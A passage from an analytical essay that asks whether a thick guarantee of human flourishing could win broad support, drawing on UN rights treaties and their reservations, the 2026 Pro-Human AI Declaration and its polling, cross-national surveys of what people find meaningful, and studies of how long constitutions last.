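| Universal Declaration (1948) | "full development of the human personality" | 48 voted for it, 8 abstained, none voted against | None; it is not a treaty | Not needed |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) | The same phrase, with "the sense of its dignity" | More than 170 | About 30 | No exit clause |
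| Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) | Abilities developed "to their fullest potential" | 196 | Just over 50 | One year's notice |

The Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises a right to play, which Cotton-Barratt's list lacks. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the convention, which is strong evidence that governments will sign thicker guarantees.

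The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that while UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, was studying the basis of human rights in the late 1940s, someone expressed surprise that bitter ideological opponents had agreed on a list of rights. They replied, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". This resembles Rawls's overlapping consensus, but Rawls wanted each group to have its own moral reasons, and it is unclear from the remark whether these opponents did. Maritain expected the argument to return when people had to rank the rights and use some to limit others.

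Disagreement returned, often in the reservations that states attach when they ratify a treaty. Zambia reserved the right to postpone free primary schooling under the Covenant, and Ireland reserved the right to let parents teach their children at home. Most of the reservations on education concern practical duties like these, which cost money or limit parents' choices. States rarely objected to the goal of fully developing the personality.

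The Convention on the Rights of the Child drew broader reservations. Saudi Arabia excluded any provision that conflicted with Islamic law, and several Muslim-majority states objected to a child's freedom of religion. Argentina declared that childhood begins at conception, while Britain declared that the Convention applied only after a live birth. Both countries could ratify because the drafters had not defined when childhood begins.

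Enforcement is weak in any case. Under the Covenant, a state promises to take steps towards these rights as far as its resources allow, and a committee of experts reviews its reports. Individuals can complain to the committee only if their country has accepted a separate protocol. The Covenant has more than five times as many parties as its protocol, and the Convention has almost four times as many as its own protocol. Some governments may stay out because the procedure is a nuisance, but we would expect such a gap if many of them liked the aims more than being held accountable for them.

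### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a recent American text, comes closer to the proposed guarantee because it concerns AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, brought together about 90 political, religious and community leaders in New Orleans in January 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives, none of whom had known who else was coming. The coalition published the declaration in March.

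It contains 33 principles, most of which deal with human control, monopolies, privacy and legal liability. A few are thick:

- AI should not replace "the foundational relationships that give life meaning", such as family, friendship and faith communities
- AI systems should "empower, rather than enfeeble" the people who use them
- AI companies should not stunt children's growth or deprive them of experiences essential to healthy development

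The endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They disagree about religion, sex, taxation and much else, yet they all endorsed a text that includes the claim that relationships give life meaning.

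But the signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. In a note on the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a page that also lists the endorsers, the Project Liberty Institute strongly supports the declaration's vision but says the provisions on liability and competition will need more detail before they can become policy. Like many of the treaty reservations, the note concerns practical duties. It doesn't object to friendship or faith. In *Pro Human Declaration* (2026), a campaign page seeking a million more names, Ekō asks people to support only the five headings under which the principles appear.

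Opposition to the technology companies may also explain much of the agreement. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, by the Institute's press officer, Hardin (2026), presents the declaration as part of a backlash against Silicon Valley. If the companies changed course or lost power, the teachers' union and the evangelicals might discover that they disagree about what strengthening families means. The coalition could still be an overlapping consensus, since many signatories plainly have moral reasons of their own, but nobody can tell until supporting the principles requires one of them to give something up.

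The people who would have to give up most are largely absent from the coalition. The listed endorsers include none of the leading AI developers. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have fiercely criticised the Institute, saying its work will slow innovation and help China. The coalition therefore spans American politics and religion but includes few of those who could make a guarantee work.

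### How the thicker principles polled

The Institute also paid for a survey of 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026. Hardin highlights the 83 per cent support for human control of AI and the 77 per cent support for protecting children from emotional exploitation. The full results, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), can be used to compare the thick principles with the others. The survey also asked people which of two principles they supported more. The last column below appears to give the share of these comparisons that each principle won, since the 33 figures average 50 per cent.

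| Principle | Agree | Preferred in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity remains in control of AI | 83% | 70% |
| No emotional exploitation of children | 77% | 69% |
| Criminal penalties for some executives | 77% | 60% |
| No stunting of children's growth | 76% | 65% |
| No limits on liberty, speech or religion | 74% | 58% |
| No replacement of family, friendship and community | 72% | 43% |
| No severe or irreversible limits on humanity's future choices | 72% | 40% |
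| AI that empowers people and does not weaken them | 71% | 51% |
| Broadly shared prosperity | 67% | 33% |
| Democratic support for major changes | 66% | 30% |

These figures show no consistent preference for thin principles over thick ones. Shared prosperity, the principle closest to a thin guarantee of resources, did worse on both measures than family bonds or protection from enfeeblement, but liberty, another thin principle, did better than either. The most popular thick principle concerns children, as one might expect if most people share Nussbaum's view that the state may set higher requirements for children's lives than for adults'.

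Small differences in the "agree" column mean little. One statement, about companies being honest about what their systems can do, appeared twice in the survey. Agreement fell from 83 per cent when people first saw it to 76 per cent near the end, and strong disagreement rose from 1 to 8 per cent. Only its place in a long questionnaire and the heading above it had changed. The thick principles came after those on human control, so part of the gap between the two groups may have the same cause.

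In another question, 73 per cent chose a statement that AI should not replace meaningful relationships, against 15 per cent who wanted to allow AI tutors and companions. This is weaker support for a thick clause than it appears, because the first statement also included extra protection for children, safety tests for chatbots and clear labels. Someone who cared only about protecting children could have chosen it.

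The survey has other limits. An organisation campaigning for the principles designed it, all respondents were likely American voters, and they gave up nothing by agreeing with a principle. Wording also has a large effect in this area. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a separate survey that asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

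### What people in other countries count as a good life

A guarantee for everyone would also need support far outside the United States. The Global Flourishing Study has asked about 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories about their happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Tyler VanderWeele, who helps lead the study, chose the first five because he thinks nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and included financial security because it helps sustain the others. In the first results, published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest.

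The study is of limited use for drafting a guarantee. It measures how well people think they are doing in areas that the researchers selected, and a person can rate her sense of purpose four out of ten without believing that anyone should guarantee it. For character, people rate their own virtue, for example whether they always act to promote good, but an Aristotelian would want to see how they behave.

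In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 17 advanced economies to say in their own words what made their lives meaningful. Family was the most common answer in 14 of them. In the other three, people most often mentioned health (Spain), material well-being (South Korea) and society (Taiwan). Countries differed much more on religion, which about 15 per cent of Americans mentioned, compared with 5 per cent or fewer everywhere else. The survey left out poorer countries, where religion would probably have come up more often.

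Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018) asked a question closer to the perfectionist's. They asked people in 27 countries how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, intelligence and length of life they would ideally choose if there were no practical limits. People in cultures that emphasise context and change, including several in East Asia, chose more moderate amounts for themselves. But the researchers found no such difference in what people wanted for an ideal society. If that result holds, people could agree on what a society should make available while wanting quite different things for themselves, as supporters of a guarantee of opportunities would hope.

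A clause about family or close relationships would probably have wide appeal, more than one that singled out worship or discovery. But people can value something without wanting a permanent institution to secure it. A mother may consider her family the best thing in her life and still think it is none of the government's business.

### Specific, enforceable and permanent clauses

The American survey offers only mixed evidence that clauses lose support as they become more specific, easier to enforce and harder to change. Criminal penalties for executives are very specific and enforceable, yet 77 per cent of voters agreed with them. They won 60 per cent of their comparisons, while the much vaguer principle that AI companies should not have undue influence over their own rules won 33 per cent.

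The difference from the treaties is probably that the voters would not go to prison themselves, whereas governments that accept complaints about social rights open themselves to criticism, and many decline. Enforcement seems to reduce support mainly among the people it would bind. If so, a rule against engineered dependence should remain popular with the public once it has penalties, because the penalties fall on manufacturers. A clause preserving human roles would have more trouble winning support, because it would bind ordinary people who would prefer a faster decision from a machine, as well as companies that wanted to automate those roles.

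Guaranteeing education to competence would bind parents, and it would provoke arguments much like those American courts have heard before. In the 1980s, Christian families in Hawkins County, Tennessee, objected to schoolbooks that introduced their children to other beliefs without explaining that those beliefs were wrong. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1987. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court sided with Maryland parents who wanted to take their children out of lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. Almost any parent can support a child's "fullest potential", but some will stop supporting it when a teacher asks the child to compare her family's way of life with others, as a clause on judgement might require.

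Among national constitutions, though, the more detailed ones tend to last longer. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton report this in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), a study of constitutions since 1789, which lasted about 19 years on average. Detail may help because it settles disputes in advance and gives more groups something to defend. A vague thick clause might therefore attract more signatures at first but lose support sooner, once people saw how courts or machines interpreted it.

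Permanence is the hardest part to test, because none of the surveys asked whether people would still support a clause that could never be repealed. States have joined treaties that are difficult to leave. The Covenant has no exit clause, and neither does its companion on civil and political rights, which North Korea tried to leave in 1997. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. But states can easily live with such a commitment when enforcement is weak, so this doesn't show that they would accept one that was both permanent and strictly enforced.

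The Pro-Human declaration gives some reason to think that its signatories would refuse a constitution that an AGI enforced for ever. Under one of its principles, AI development must not irreversibly limit "our agency over our future", and 72 per cent of the voters agreed with the version in the survey. Such a constitution would be hard to reconcile with this principle, even if every clause in it were popular. Elkins and his co-authors also found that constitutions last longer when people can amend them without too much difficulty. People who want a thick guarantee to survive may therefore do better to make it amendable.

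India's constitution of 1950 takes a cautious approach, setting ambitious aims that guide the government but that no court can enforce. One is the "full enjoyment of leisure and social and cultural opportunities", which is as thick as anything in the treaties. Another was free schooling for all children up to the age of 14 within ten years. The government missed that deadline by decades, but the aim stayed in the text, and campaigners and judges kept returning to it. In 2002 Parliament amended the constitution to make schooling from six to 14 an enforceable right, though leisure and culture are still only aims.
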